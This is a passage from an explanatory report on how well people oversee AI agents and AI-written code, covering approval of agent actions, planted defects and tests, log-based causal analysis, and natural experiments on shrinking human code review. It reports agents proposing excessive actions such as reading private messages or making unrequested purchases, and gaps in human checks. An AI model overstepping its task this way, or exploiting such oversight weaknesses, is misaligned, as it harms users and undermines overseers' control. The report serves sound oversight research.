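An independent study found that people caught far more. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people who don't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

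Several differences could explain why this hit rate is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions that named the recipient, the data or the amount of money, whereas Anthropic's testers saw commands. Yan's session was short, with too few prompts to tire anyone. And more than a third of the actions were excessive, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious.

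Even the 59.6% figure depends on what counts as an error. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Many people would welcome that call. Excluding it, participants blocked 68% of the excessive actions.

Yan's figures also show how much an approval rate depends on the mix of actions. Participants approved about 73% of all the actions they saw. If only five in every 1,000 actions had been excessive, and participants had approved each kind of action at the same rate as before, they would have approved about 94% overall. An analyst who saw only the two overall rates might conclude that participants were much less careful in the second case.

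Yan also tested whether people do better with fewer prompts. Another 44 participants reviewed only ten actions, including all seven excessive ones, because a model automatically approved eight of the necessary ones. They blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, so removing routine prompts brought no visible improvement. The groups were too small to rule out a benefit, and the study can't show what would happen to someone who answers hundreds of prompts a day.

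### From checking code to fixing it

Permission prompts concern the actions an agent takes while working. The finished work can also be faulty, and approving it requires a different kind of check. In Dissanayake and colleagues' laboratory study, people often checked an agent's code and still failed to fix a planted defect. The code passed the test that participants had to run, so nothing on the screen signaled a problem.

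One task involved code to total a customer's charges, including approved, refunded and cancelled amounts. The planted defect made the program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance above zero and could work out what was wrong.

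The researchers recorded how far each attempt got. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they began the second of two rounds.

| Stage reached | All tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent-defect tasks | 71 | 36 | 35 |
| Some checking beyond the required test | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checking aimed at a requirement of the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
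| Participant recognized the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 28 | 10 | 18 |

The largest loss came between checking something and checking the right thing. In 23 tasks, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In five others, they produced evidence of the defect and didn't realize what it meant. (Two of the 28 fixes came from participants who skipped the middle stages, for example by reading the code and editing it directly.)

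A log that only counted checks would not have shown that participants improved between rounds. They did extra checking in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, yet the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They had targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. Either feedback or practice may have caused this, since everyone went through the rounds in the same order.

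Typing speed and the amount of cursor movement also didn't distinguish the tasks in which participants fixed the defect from those in which they missed it, but pauses did. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it. They also took longer when they fixed it, at 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8.

Some of that quiet time was probably careful reading. But causation could also run the other way, since someone who has noticed a defect needs time to think about how to fix it. In an ordinary usage log, a pause could equally mean that the user had stepped away. The finding is a reason not to treat clicks and messages as a measure of care, but pauses aren't a reliable measure either.

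The results also depended heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in another task, so a study using only one of these kinds of defect would have given a very different picture of how well people review. The overall rate of 39% therefore describes this set of defects and these participants. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents showed no such relationship with the share of defects fixed, which is a further reason not to assume that heavy users of a product are better at overseeing it.

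### Planted tests in live work

People may behave differently in a laboratory because the work isn't theirs. Researchers could avoid this by planting errors in real work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes inserting artificial failures, outputs known to be bad and replays of near misses among the actions people are asked to approve, and recording how many they catch. It also proposes that the system slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people when reviewers have more to approve than they can handle.

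Airports have tested their screeners this way for years. A technique called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

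*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at one European airport took across four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the X-ray machines. Screeners who did better on the planted images were also more likely to catch the real items, so the images were useful for comparing screeners. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so their results on the images overstated how much they would catch.

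The number of tests needed depends on the question. Anthropic tested 1,053 people once each to estimate an average. Comparing individuals takes far more tests per person. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. They needed roughly 100 tests per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were challenging enough, and at least 357 to reach 0.9. The airport planted images on 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a developer who answered 50 prompts a day would need about 14 weeks to complete 100 tests and about a year to complete 357, assuming developers' scores vary as much as screeners' do.

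More frequent tests would produce results sooner, but they would also change the behavior they measure. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that people are more likely to miss threats that seldom occur. Airports plant threat images partly to counter this by making threats appear more often. If a software company planted many dangerous commands, its users might become more alert, and the company would then overestimate how many they would catch without the tests.

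The extra alertness may not last. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence about how often people need a reminder.

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers estimated that 34% looked unrealistic, either because the item was badly positioned or because no attacker would put it there. Screeners can learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons. Planted commands could have the same weakness. An instruction to erase a customer database would stand out in a session about the color of a button, whereas a real mistake would probably be related to the task.

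Organizations also have to keep the tests suitably difficult. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may replace images that nearly everyone spots and reassess those that people often miss, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, in *Aviation Security* (2016). Such changes make hit rates harder to compare over time. In Buser and colleagues' study, the airport's hit rate rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the images.

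**Consent.** Airport screeners know that the system tests them, but they don't know which bags contain planted images. Software users could likewise agree to occasional tests without knowing when each will come. People who agree may be more careful than those who refuse, so the results might not apply to everyone. Tests at work also raise the question of what employers do with the scores. In the European Union, screeners who score too low must take extra training. Buser and colleagues note that a measure with consequences for an individual should have a reliability of at least 0.8, which takes more tests than comparing groups does.

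A planted command must never run, even if the user approves it. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the words on the screen. The real action behind the prompt also needs its own review, just as a screener checks the bag again once the planted image has gone. Planted defects in code are riskier than planted commands, because someone may copy the code or build on it before the test ends. The researchers would have to track every defect and remove it before the code reached customers. They should also tell users promptly about each test, so that nobody spends time investigating an attack that never happened.

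Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate false-alarm rates for airport screeners, because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid, and the system recorded only the total number of bags stopped. A software company could check for false alarms, because a coding agent's log records every prompt that a user rejects. The company could use planted commands to measure the hit rate, and someone who knows the project could grade a sample of the rejected real prompts to estimate how many rejections were false alarms.

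## Can statistical adjustment turn a log correlation into a causal estimate?

Planting errors requires an experiment, but many analysts have only the logs. They can try to correct for confounders through statistical adjustment, by comparing people or conversations that are alike in every recorded respect except the behavior of interest. Two teams with access to Facebook's data tested this method by comparing adjusted estimates with the results of randomized experiments. Adjustment removed nearly all the bias in one study, but typical estimates in the other were still about three to five times too high.

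### Comparing like with like

In the earlier example, links seemed to increase checking only because tenants with a letter to send checked more often and also got more links. An analyst who knew which tenants had a letter to send could use matching, which here means comparing those tenants only with one another, and tenants who were just curious only with one another. Within each group, checking is equally common with and without a link, so the adjusted effect is zero, which is correct.

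Exact matches become scarce when analysts use many traits. They often combine the traits into a propensity score, which here is the estimated probability that a conversation with those traits would contain a link. They then divide the conversations into bands with similar scores, find the difference in checking within each band, and average the differences:

adjusted effect = sum over all bands of (share of linked conversations in the band) × (checking rate with a link − checking rate without one)

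Regression makes a similar adjustment with an equation that predicts checking from the link and the other traits together. Analysts can include fixed effects, which give each category, such as each type of task, its own baseline. The estimate then relies only on comparisons between conversations in the same category.

These methods rest on two assumptions, which Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) set out in *Close Enough?*, a study of online advertising. The first, no hidden confounders, is that among conversations with the same recorded traits, whether an answer has a link is unrelated to how likely the user was to check anyway. No analysis of the log can confirm this. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of conversation could have had a link or gone without. If a chatbot adds links to all its answers to legal questions, the log contains no legal answers without links to compare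 them with.

### Comparing people with themselves

A careful tenant is probably careful in most of her conversations. Comparing her conversations with and without links removes the influence of everything about her that stays the same, including traits the logs don't record. This comparison assumes that nothing else relevant changes along with the links. For instance, that assumption could fail if she gets links when she asks about her lease but not when she asks for a recipe, since more may be at stake in the lease question.

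*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the company's employees over time and found that the same person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. So the correlation can't be due only to more productive employees adopting the tools. But an engineer might adopt a tool because a large project is starting, and the project alone could increase how much code they write.

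### Testing for hidden confounders

Analysts can check for hidden confounding with a negative control, an outcome that the behavior could not have affected. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) cites a study of friends' influence on each other's health, in which Cohen-Cole and Fletcher found apparent effects on acne, height and headaches. Friends don't affect each other's height, so something else must have produced at least that result.

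The AI Fluency Index contains a rough negative control. Users clarified their goal more often in conversations with iteration, although they normally do so before they iterate. If adjusting for the task and the user eliminated that gap, an adjusted gap in questioning would be more credible. But this test assumes that the same confounders affect both outcomes. A user who suddenly doubts an answer may both iterate and question it, and the negative control wouldn't detect this confounder because her doubt came too late to affect her opening message.

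Sensitivity analysis takes a different approach and asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. In the simplest case, the confounder is a trait that a person either has or lacks, and it has the same effect on everyone:

false gap = effect of the trait on the outcome × difference between the groups in how common the trait is

A trait that raises the chance of checking by 20 percentage points would create a false gap of four points between two groups if it were 20 points more common in one of them. The calculation can't show whether such a trait exists, so the analyst has to judge whether one that strong is plausible.

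### Long-tenure users in the Economic Index

Anthropic (2026) used regression in the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The analysis compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users, in conversations from February 5 to 12, 2026. The outcome was whether Claude judged the conversation successful after reading it.

| Conversations compared | Long-tenure users' advantage in success rate |
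|---|---|
| All | About 5 points |
| Same task and type of request | About 3 points |
| Also the same model, purpose and country | About 4 points |

Long-tenure users were more likely to be using Claude for work, so some of the initial gap could have come from differences in their tasks. The second row compares conversations only within the same type of task, such as valuing companies. A gap remained, so the types of task probably don't explain the whole difference. The third row does the same for the choice of model and the user's country.

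Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with practice, but acknowledges that early adopters may be more technical and that people who got good results may have been more likely to stay. Controlling for task or country can't rule out these explanations. Because all the conversations come from a single week, everyone with longer tenure also joined earlier, so the data can't separate the effect of tenure from that of joining early. Tasks in the same category can also differ in difficulty. For example, a listed company with published accounts is easier to value than a startup.

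A sensitivity calculation can estimate how large these hidden differences would have to be. In its June study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that sessions at least partly succeeded 77% of the time for users who seemed to be novices in the subject, and 91% to 92% of the time for those with intermediate expertise or more. If expertise had a similar effect of about 15 points in chats, it would have to be about 27 points more common among long-tenure users to explain the whole four-point gap. That is a large difference, but early adopters were an unusual group, and several smaller differences could add up to the same gap. The two studies measured success differently, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

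The gap could also come from errors in how Claude classifies conversations. Suppose 80% of conversations succeed in both groups, but Claude correctly classifies 90% of the successes among long-tenure users and 85% among newer users. If it mislabels failures as successes equally often in both groups, the data will show a four-point advantage that doesn't exist. Accuracy could differ this way if long-tenure users state their goals more clearly or are more likely to say that an answer worked.

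Anthropic raised a similar possibility in June, after finding that managers had a slightly higher rate of "verified success" than software engineers. That measure depended partly on users confirming in the transcript that they had what they wanted, and managers may be more inclined to do so.

Such labels would be an even bigger problem in a study of whether checking works. In the June study, a user's objection to Claude's output counted as evidence of failure, and explicit approval as evidence of success. A tenant who catches a wrong notice period and objects would therefore add to the evidence of failure, while one who misses the mistake and thanks Claude would add to the evidence of success. Matching the two tenants on every other trait wouldn't correct this. The researchers would need a measure of success that doesn't depend on the user's reaction, such as an expert's grading of the final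 letter.

### Controls that add bias

Adding controls can make an estimate worse if the behavior being studied changes one of them. For example, longer conversations offer more chances to check, which is a reason to control for length, but checking also makes conversations longer.

Suppose checking has no effect on whether a task succeeds. Of 1,000 conversations, half involve easy tasks, which succeed 90% of the time, and half involve hard ones, which succeed 50% of the time. Half of the conversations in each group include checking. A conversation becomes long if the task is hard, the user checks, or both.

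| Task | User checks? | Length | Conversations | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | No | Short | 250 | 225 |
| Easy | Yes | Long | 250 | 225 |
| Hard | No | Long | 250 | 125 |
| Hard | Yes | Long | 250 | 125 |

Checking has no effect in this example, and overall 70% of conversations succeed with or without it. Among long conversations, however, 70% succeed with a check and only 50% without one. An analyst who compares conversations of the same length would wrongly conclude that checking raises success by 20 points. The gap appears because a long conversation without a check must involve a hard task, while a long one with a check may involve an easy task.

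Controlling for conversation length can also hide a real benefit of checking. If checking leads users to request corrections, those requests add turns, so comparing only conversations of equal length leaves out part of how checking helps.

The usual solution is to control only for things that happened before the behavior. An analyst could compare a tenant who checks at her fourth message with others who also reached a fourth message but had not yet checked. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon and colleagues similarly used information that Facebook recorded before people could see the ad.

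The task controls in the Economic Index raise the same issue. If people learn over six months which tasks Claude handles well, their better choice of tasks is an effect of experience, and comparing only conversations about the same task removes that effect from the estimate. The fall from five points to three could therefore reflect learning as well as confounding.

### Adjusted estimates compared with experiments

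Researchers can test adjustment directly when they have a randomized experiment on the same question. They calculate the effect from the experiment, set its control group aside, and try to reach the same estimate by adjusting ordinary data. Facebook employees were among the researchers on both of the Facebook tests described here.

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) compares statistically adjusted estimates with the results of 15 US advertising experiments. In half of the experiments, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three with every method tried.

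The later study by Gordon and colleagues covered 663 experiments from 2019 and 2020, with a median of about 7.3 million users each. Facebook randomly divided each ad's target audience into a test group that could see the ad and a control group that couldn't. In the typical experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad. The researchers then ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who had seen the ad with those who hadn't.

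The researchers adjusted for more than 5,000 traits, including age, interests, recent activity and past responses to the advertiser. One method grouped people by propensity score. The other, double machine learning, predicted who would see the ad and who would respond, then used both predictions to correct the comparison. The table shows each method's median estimate of the increase caused by the ads.

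| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning came closer to the experimental results than an unadjusted comparison did in roughly four-fifths of cases, but its estimates still differed significantly from those results in about three-quarters of cases. Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to missing data than to the methods. Whether someone sees an ad depends on when they visit Facebook, which other advertisers are bidding, and predictions that Facebook keeps updating. The company doesn't normally store all this information for later analysis.

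Eckles and Bakshy got a much better result when they studied whether people share a web page because a friend has shared it. For a small, random selection of user–page pairs, Facebook hid friends' posts about the page. Users shared the page 0.130% of the time when they could see a friend's post and 0.019% of the time when Facebook had hidden it, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

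The researchers then replaced the experimental control group with 677 million ordinary cases in which a user had not seen a friend share the page. People tend to have friends with similar interests, so this comparison greatly exaggerated the friends' influence until the researchers adjusted for the right variables.

| Adjusted for | Apparent effect of a friend's post on sharing | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
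| Nothing | 28.5 times as likely | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.5 times | 231% |
| Age, gender and general Facebook activity | 20.0 times | 195% |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 times | 31% |
| All 3,719 variables | 7.4 times | 10% |

Adjusting for age and gender removed little of the bias. Adjusting for how often the user had shared pages from the same website in the previous six months removed much more. That history reflected an interest in the site, which made people more likely both to have friends who shared its pages and to share them even without their friends' influence. Adjusting for all the variables removed 97% of the bias. It removed much less for websites that had been unpopular before the study, because few users had shared anything from them.

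Some smaller studies also seem to support adjustment, but at least one of them had not established that there was any bias to remove. In this 2008 trial, described by Eckles and Bakshy, Shadish and colleagues randomly assigned 445 college students either to choose between a math and a vocabulary exercise or to be given one at random. They concluded that adjusted results could approximate randomized ones, but the unadjusted results from students who chose were already statistically indistinguishable from the randomized results.

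### Why the two Facebook studies disagree

Gordon and colleagues also had up to a month of data on people's earlier responses to each advertiser, so having data on past behavior doesn't by itself explain the difference. In Eckles and Bakshy's study, most of the confounding seems to have come from a lasting interest in a website, which past sharing measured well. In advertising, exposure also depended on circumstances at the moment of each visit, which the recorded history didn't capture.

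Even adjustment as good as Eckles and Bakshy's could give a badly wrong answer when the true effect is small. Their best estimate was about 10% too high, which hardly matters when the true effect is to make sharing 6.8 times as likely. But if an ad makes purchases 1.05 times as likely, a 10% overestimate raises that figure to about 1.15, so a 5% increase looks like a 15% increase.

Adjustment is most likely to succeed when the data include the reasons some people engaged in the behavior and others didn't, at least the reasons that also affect the outcome. Smaller effects require more complete data on those reasons.

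### Do AI usage logs contain enough information?

For a study of checking, the closest equivalent to past sharing is how often the same person has checked before. This could be a powerful control because, as Yazan and colleagues found, some people check nearly everything and others almost nothing. The controls listed in Anthropic's March report describe the conversation and the user's country, but not the person's behavior in earlier conversations. Outside researchers can't add this history through Anthropic Insights because it doesn't let them follow users over time.

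Anthropic itself can link a person's sessions. For the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) combined survey answers from about 9,700 people with up to 20 recent sessions each. But 20 sessions would give only a rough measure of a habit. If users check facts in 8.7% of conversations, as in the AI Fluency Index, the average person would do so fewer than two times in 20 sessions. Analysts would need a longer history, which new users wouldn't have. It would also miss people who habitually check facts outside the platform.

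Even a complete history wouldn't include the reason someone checked a particular answer. The tenant may challenge the notice period because a neighbor has just told her it is three months. That information makes her more likely both to check the answer and to correct the letter. If the log doesn't include what the neighbor told her, no adjustment can separate the effect of checking from the effect of what she already knew. This resembles the advertising problem, in which the missing information concerned the moment of exposure.

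Logs are better suited to studying the effects of features of the AI's answers, such as whether links lead people to check them. Whether an answer contains a link depends on the text the model received and on chance, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If the company keeps everything the model received, including hidden instructions and search results, the log contains all the systematic reasons for the link. The analyst still has to adjust for anything in that text that also predicts checking, such as a request for sources, and needs similar conversations without links for comparison.

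Many gaps in published logs are small. The success gap in the Economic Index and the gap in fact-checking between conversations with and without artifacts are both about four points. Gaps this small would be weak evidence of cause even after adjustment, because modest hidden differences could produce them. The gap in questioning between conversations with and without iteration is much larger, but conversation length might be a strong enough confounder to explain it.

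Neither Facebook study examined checking, so analysts can't use their error rates to correct estimates from AI logs. An AI company could measure the error in its own data by removing links from a random selection of answers and comparing the effect on checking with an adjusted estimate from ordinary conversations. If the two agreed for several features, analysts would have more reason to trust adjustment for similar features they couldn't randomize.

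## What can natural experiments show about oversight?

Statistical adjustment fails when a log doesn't record why people checked some answers and not others. Analysts can sometimes get around this by finding an event that users didn't choose, such as a company's change to a default setting. If the event changes conditions for some people but not for comparable others, it is a natural experiment. Researchers have used such events mostly to measure how AI affects the amount of work people finish, and much less often to study checking.

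### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a chatbot company adds links to the law to its legal answers on June 1, but only for paying customers. The table shows how often each group checks an answer.

| | May | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers (links from June 1) | 12% | 18% | +6 points |
| Free users (no links) | 8% | 11% | +3 points |

The six-point rise among paying customers overstates the effect of the links, because free users also checked more in June, perhaps after a news story about bad legal advice from a chatbot. The seven-point gap between the groups in June is also misleading, because paying customers already checked more in May. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

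(18% − 12%) − (11% − 8%) = 3 points

This calculation removes any lasting difference between the groups and any change that affects both equally. It relies on the parallel trends assumption, which here means that without the links, paying customers' checking would also have risen by three points. Analysts can't observe this directly, but they can see whether the two groups moved together in earlier months. That test can't detect a separate change that begins in June, such as a training course for paying customers.

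The answer also depends on whether "parallel" means an equal rise in percentage points or an equal percentage increase. Free users' checking rose by three points, or 37.5%. If the news story had raised paying customers' checking by the same percentage, their rate would have reached 16.5% without the links, so the links would have added only 1.5 points.

### When Cursor made its agent the default

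Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago applied this method to Cursor, which released a coding agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way to generate code. Schulz reports in a post on Cursor's website, *The productivity impact of coding agents*, that organizations already using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests after the change, relative to the trend in organizations that weren't using it.

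The comparison involved 24 organizations with Cursor and eight without, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). The 39% comes from a much smaller sample than other parts of the study, which used data on 86,665 developers. With only eight organizations in the comparison group, an unusual few months at one of them could noticeably change the estimate.

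Cursor chose the date of the change, so the result can't be due to developers switching to the agent just as they became busier. But the organizations had chosen to use Cursor. If they were also growing faster than the other eight, their merges might have increased more anyway. The 39% also includes the effect of anything else Cursor improved over the same period.

Sarkar also found that experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's newsletter summary, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, 6.6 more years of experience went with a 6% higher acceptance rate. This is an ordinary correlation, because the change of default didn't alter anyone's experience. Schulz suggests that experienced developers may be better at directing agents, more confident in their ability to evaluate code, or working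 on better-defined tasks. They could also be reading the code less carefully, which an acceptance rate can't rule out.

### What merges and reverts say about review

Like an approval, a merge doesn't show how closely anyone read the change. If reviewers' total time had stayed the same, 39% more merges would have left them 28% less time for each one. But the same 39% increase could also have occurred if reviewers had worked longer hours to keep up.

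Sarkar found no significant change over the following six months in the share of merges that developers later reverted, or undid. That might seem to show that review stayed as good as before. But developers can revert a faulty change only if someone notices the fault:

revert rate = share of merged changes that are faulty × share of faulty changes that developers revert

The revert rate is 2% whether 4% of changes are faulty and developers revert half of them, or 8% are faulty and they revert a quarter. Less careful reading could lead from the first case to the second, because more faults would get through and a larger share of them would go unnoticed afterwards. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The steady revert rate is therefore some evidence against a surge of obvious failures, but a poor measure of how well people reviewed the code.

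### A firm that ordered a doubling of output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines review directly at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer reached about twice its early-2025 level in April 2026, and review changed greatly over the study period.

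| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, so for every 100 before the order, there were later 310. At these rates, 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the later 310. The number without human review therefore grew about ninefold, even though people reviewed more pull requests in total.

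Merges and reverts barely reflected this. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He, Agarwal and colleagues take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that the measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. An analyst with only merge and revert figures, like those in the published summaries of Sarkar's study, could easily have missed the change in human review.

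The researchers couldn't isolate the effect of the order because it applied to everyone on the same day. But developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could use a method called staggered difference-in-differences. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Estimates of the average increase in output ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, and the two lowest were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

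Some of this spread comes from the choice of comparison group. Simple versions of the method can compare later adopters with early ones, which distorts the comparison if the early adopters' output is still rising because of AI. The two lowest estimates came from methods that compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet started using AI.

The researchers have no such comparison for the fall in human review, because the company moved all its developers to automated review at about the same time. When they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others.

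AI may still have affected human review. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 changes a week, and developers who use AI push the total to 150. If reviewers then skip a third of all changes, whoever wrote them, review will fall equally for AI users and non-users. Difference-in-differences will give an effect of zero even though AI caused the entire fall. The method needs a comparison group that the event doesn't affect. Colleagues who share reviewers are affected, so a comparison between companies would be better.

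The same problem may affect public data. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined GitHub projects for AI research and development. AI-written pull requests were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review than others, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. Comments per line of code had fallen by roughly half since early 2024 for both AI-written and other pull requests. Reviewers with too much AI-written code to read could have commented less on everything, but other changes over that period could also explain the fall.

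### When projects choose their own moment

Open-source projects decide for themselves when to adopt an AI tool, which makes the parallel trends assumption harder to defend. As with Anthropic's employees, a team may adopt a tool just as it begins a large piece of work.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The researchers dated adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. They matched projects on characteristics that included activity in each of the previous six months, so a project that was already speeding up would be compared with others that were too. Matching can't account for plans that hadn't yet affected activity.

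The projects added far more code in the first two months, but the gain then disappeared. Warnings from software that scans code for possible problems rose by 30% and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%, and both increases lasted.

Larger programs produce more warnings, so these results don't necessarily mean that people reviewed the code less carefully. When the researchers accounted for the growth of the code, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, although the code was still about 9% more complex than expected. The study didn't measure review itself. A settings file shows only that someone on the project tried Cursor, so the effect of heavy use could be larger.

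In a related study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) found that among projects that already used AI coding tools, code complexity was higher than in the comparison group two months before the first agent-written pull request. The agent can't have caused a difference that came before it. The researchers saw no sustained difference in earlier trends but describe the result as concerning.

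Their selection rule may also have exaggerated the gains in output. A project counted as an adopter only if it had at least ten agent-written pull requests. This rule excluded projects that tried an agent a few times and then gave up or became inactive, but it did not apply to the comparison projects. The problem resembles immortal time bias, because projects had to stay active for some time to qualify as adopters.

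### Bans, outages and model releases

Governments sometimes cut off access to an AI system on a date that users didn't choose. *Beyond Code* (2025) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in this way and estimated an immediate 8.7% fall in the productivity of software developers there. Some Italians probably got around the ban with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. The measured effect is then an average over people who lost access and people who kept it:

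measured effect = effect on people who lost access × share who lost access

If a fifth of developers kept access, a measured fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 10.9% among the rest.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses a more recent interruption. A US export control directive made Anthropic's Fable 5 model unavailable to all customers from June 12 to July 1, 2026, though they could still use weaker models. The study compares Fable 5 users with developers who had never used it, before, during and after the suspension. The period after the suspension provides a second test, because an effect of losing the model should reverse when people get it back.

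The outcome in that study is the share of pull requests merged, but the same design could show whether people interrupt a weaker model more often. The result would still be hard to interpret. A weaker model probably makes more mistakes, so people could interrupt it more often without being any more careful. They might also save their hardest work until the better model returns.

A complete outage is less useful for studying checking, because it leaves people with no AI output to check. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) mentions the November 2025 failure at the internet services company Cloudflare that disrupted ChatGPT, but the study used diaries to examine how knowledge workers coped without AI. An outage that disabled only an automated code reviewer would be more informative, because researchers could see whether people reviewed more of the code themselves.

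Model releases are frequent but often reach everyone at once. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) reports that server errors on the unchanged version of a design platform's product fell from 1.3% of tasks to 0.3% when the platform switched to a newer model partway through the experiment. It warns that the drop isn't a causal estimate, because the platform's traffic and the season were also changing.

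He, Agarwal and colleagues compared AI users with non-users to see whether users' output rose more after each of three model releases. None of the differences was statistically significant. As a placebo test, they repeated the calculation for an invented release in August 2025 and found an apparent gain of about 9%, also not significant, which shows how imprecise the method was. Only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and such comparison groups will keep shrinking as AI use spreads.

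Researchers also have to choose how long to track behavior after a release. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026), which studies how changes in the cost and quality of OpenAI's models affected online reviews, uses a seven-day window to limit interference from other events. A week might be long enough to see people react to a new model, but not to see whether they gradually stop checking its output.

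*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of two products made by the AI search company Perplexity, comes closer to measuring checking. It compares cases in which the same person sent nearly identical opening requests to a chat product, Search, and an agent, Computer. Requests to check something made up 10.5% of follow-up messages to the agent and 9.7% of those to the chat product. Users stopped the agent in 3.7% of sessions and the chat product in 3.4%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

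The comparison also depends on the unit of analysis. The 1,000 pairs of sessions contained 8,414 follow-ups to the agent and 7,093 to the chat product. That works out at about 0.88 requests to check per agent session and 0.69 per chat session, a difference of 28%. But agent sessions lasted 26 minutes on average, compared with 33 seconds for chat, so users stopped the agent far less often per minute of work. The study suggests that users largely trusted the agent to finish. They may also have been away from the screen, or have relied on the agent to ask before acting, since it requested approval in 24% of sessions.

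The study calls these pairs natural experiments, but the users chose which product to use each time. Someone who got a poor answer from Search might have sent the same request to Computer and checked the second answer more carefully because of the first. Matching the requests controls for the wording of the task but not for what the person had already learned.

### A mistake in child-welfare scores

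None of these studies shows whether people catch errors. To find that out, researchers need to know where the errors are, and sometimes they can identify them from a software fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a fault in a tool that helps child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate.

The tool, introduced in August 2016, uses county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. It flagged a report if a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation. For a time, the software fed the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real values. Most of the resulting scores were correct or nearly so, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated what each score should have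 been.

Staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports, but only 57% of those that the tool had flagged by mistake. They declined to investigate the other 43% of these reports, even though declining required the extra step of getting approval.

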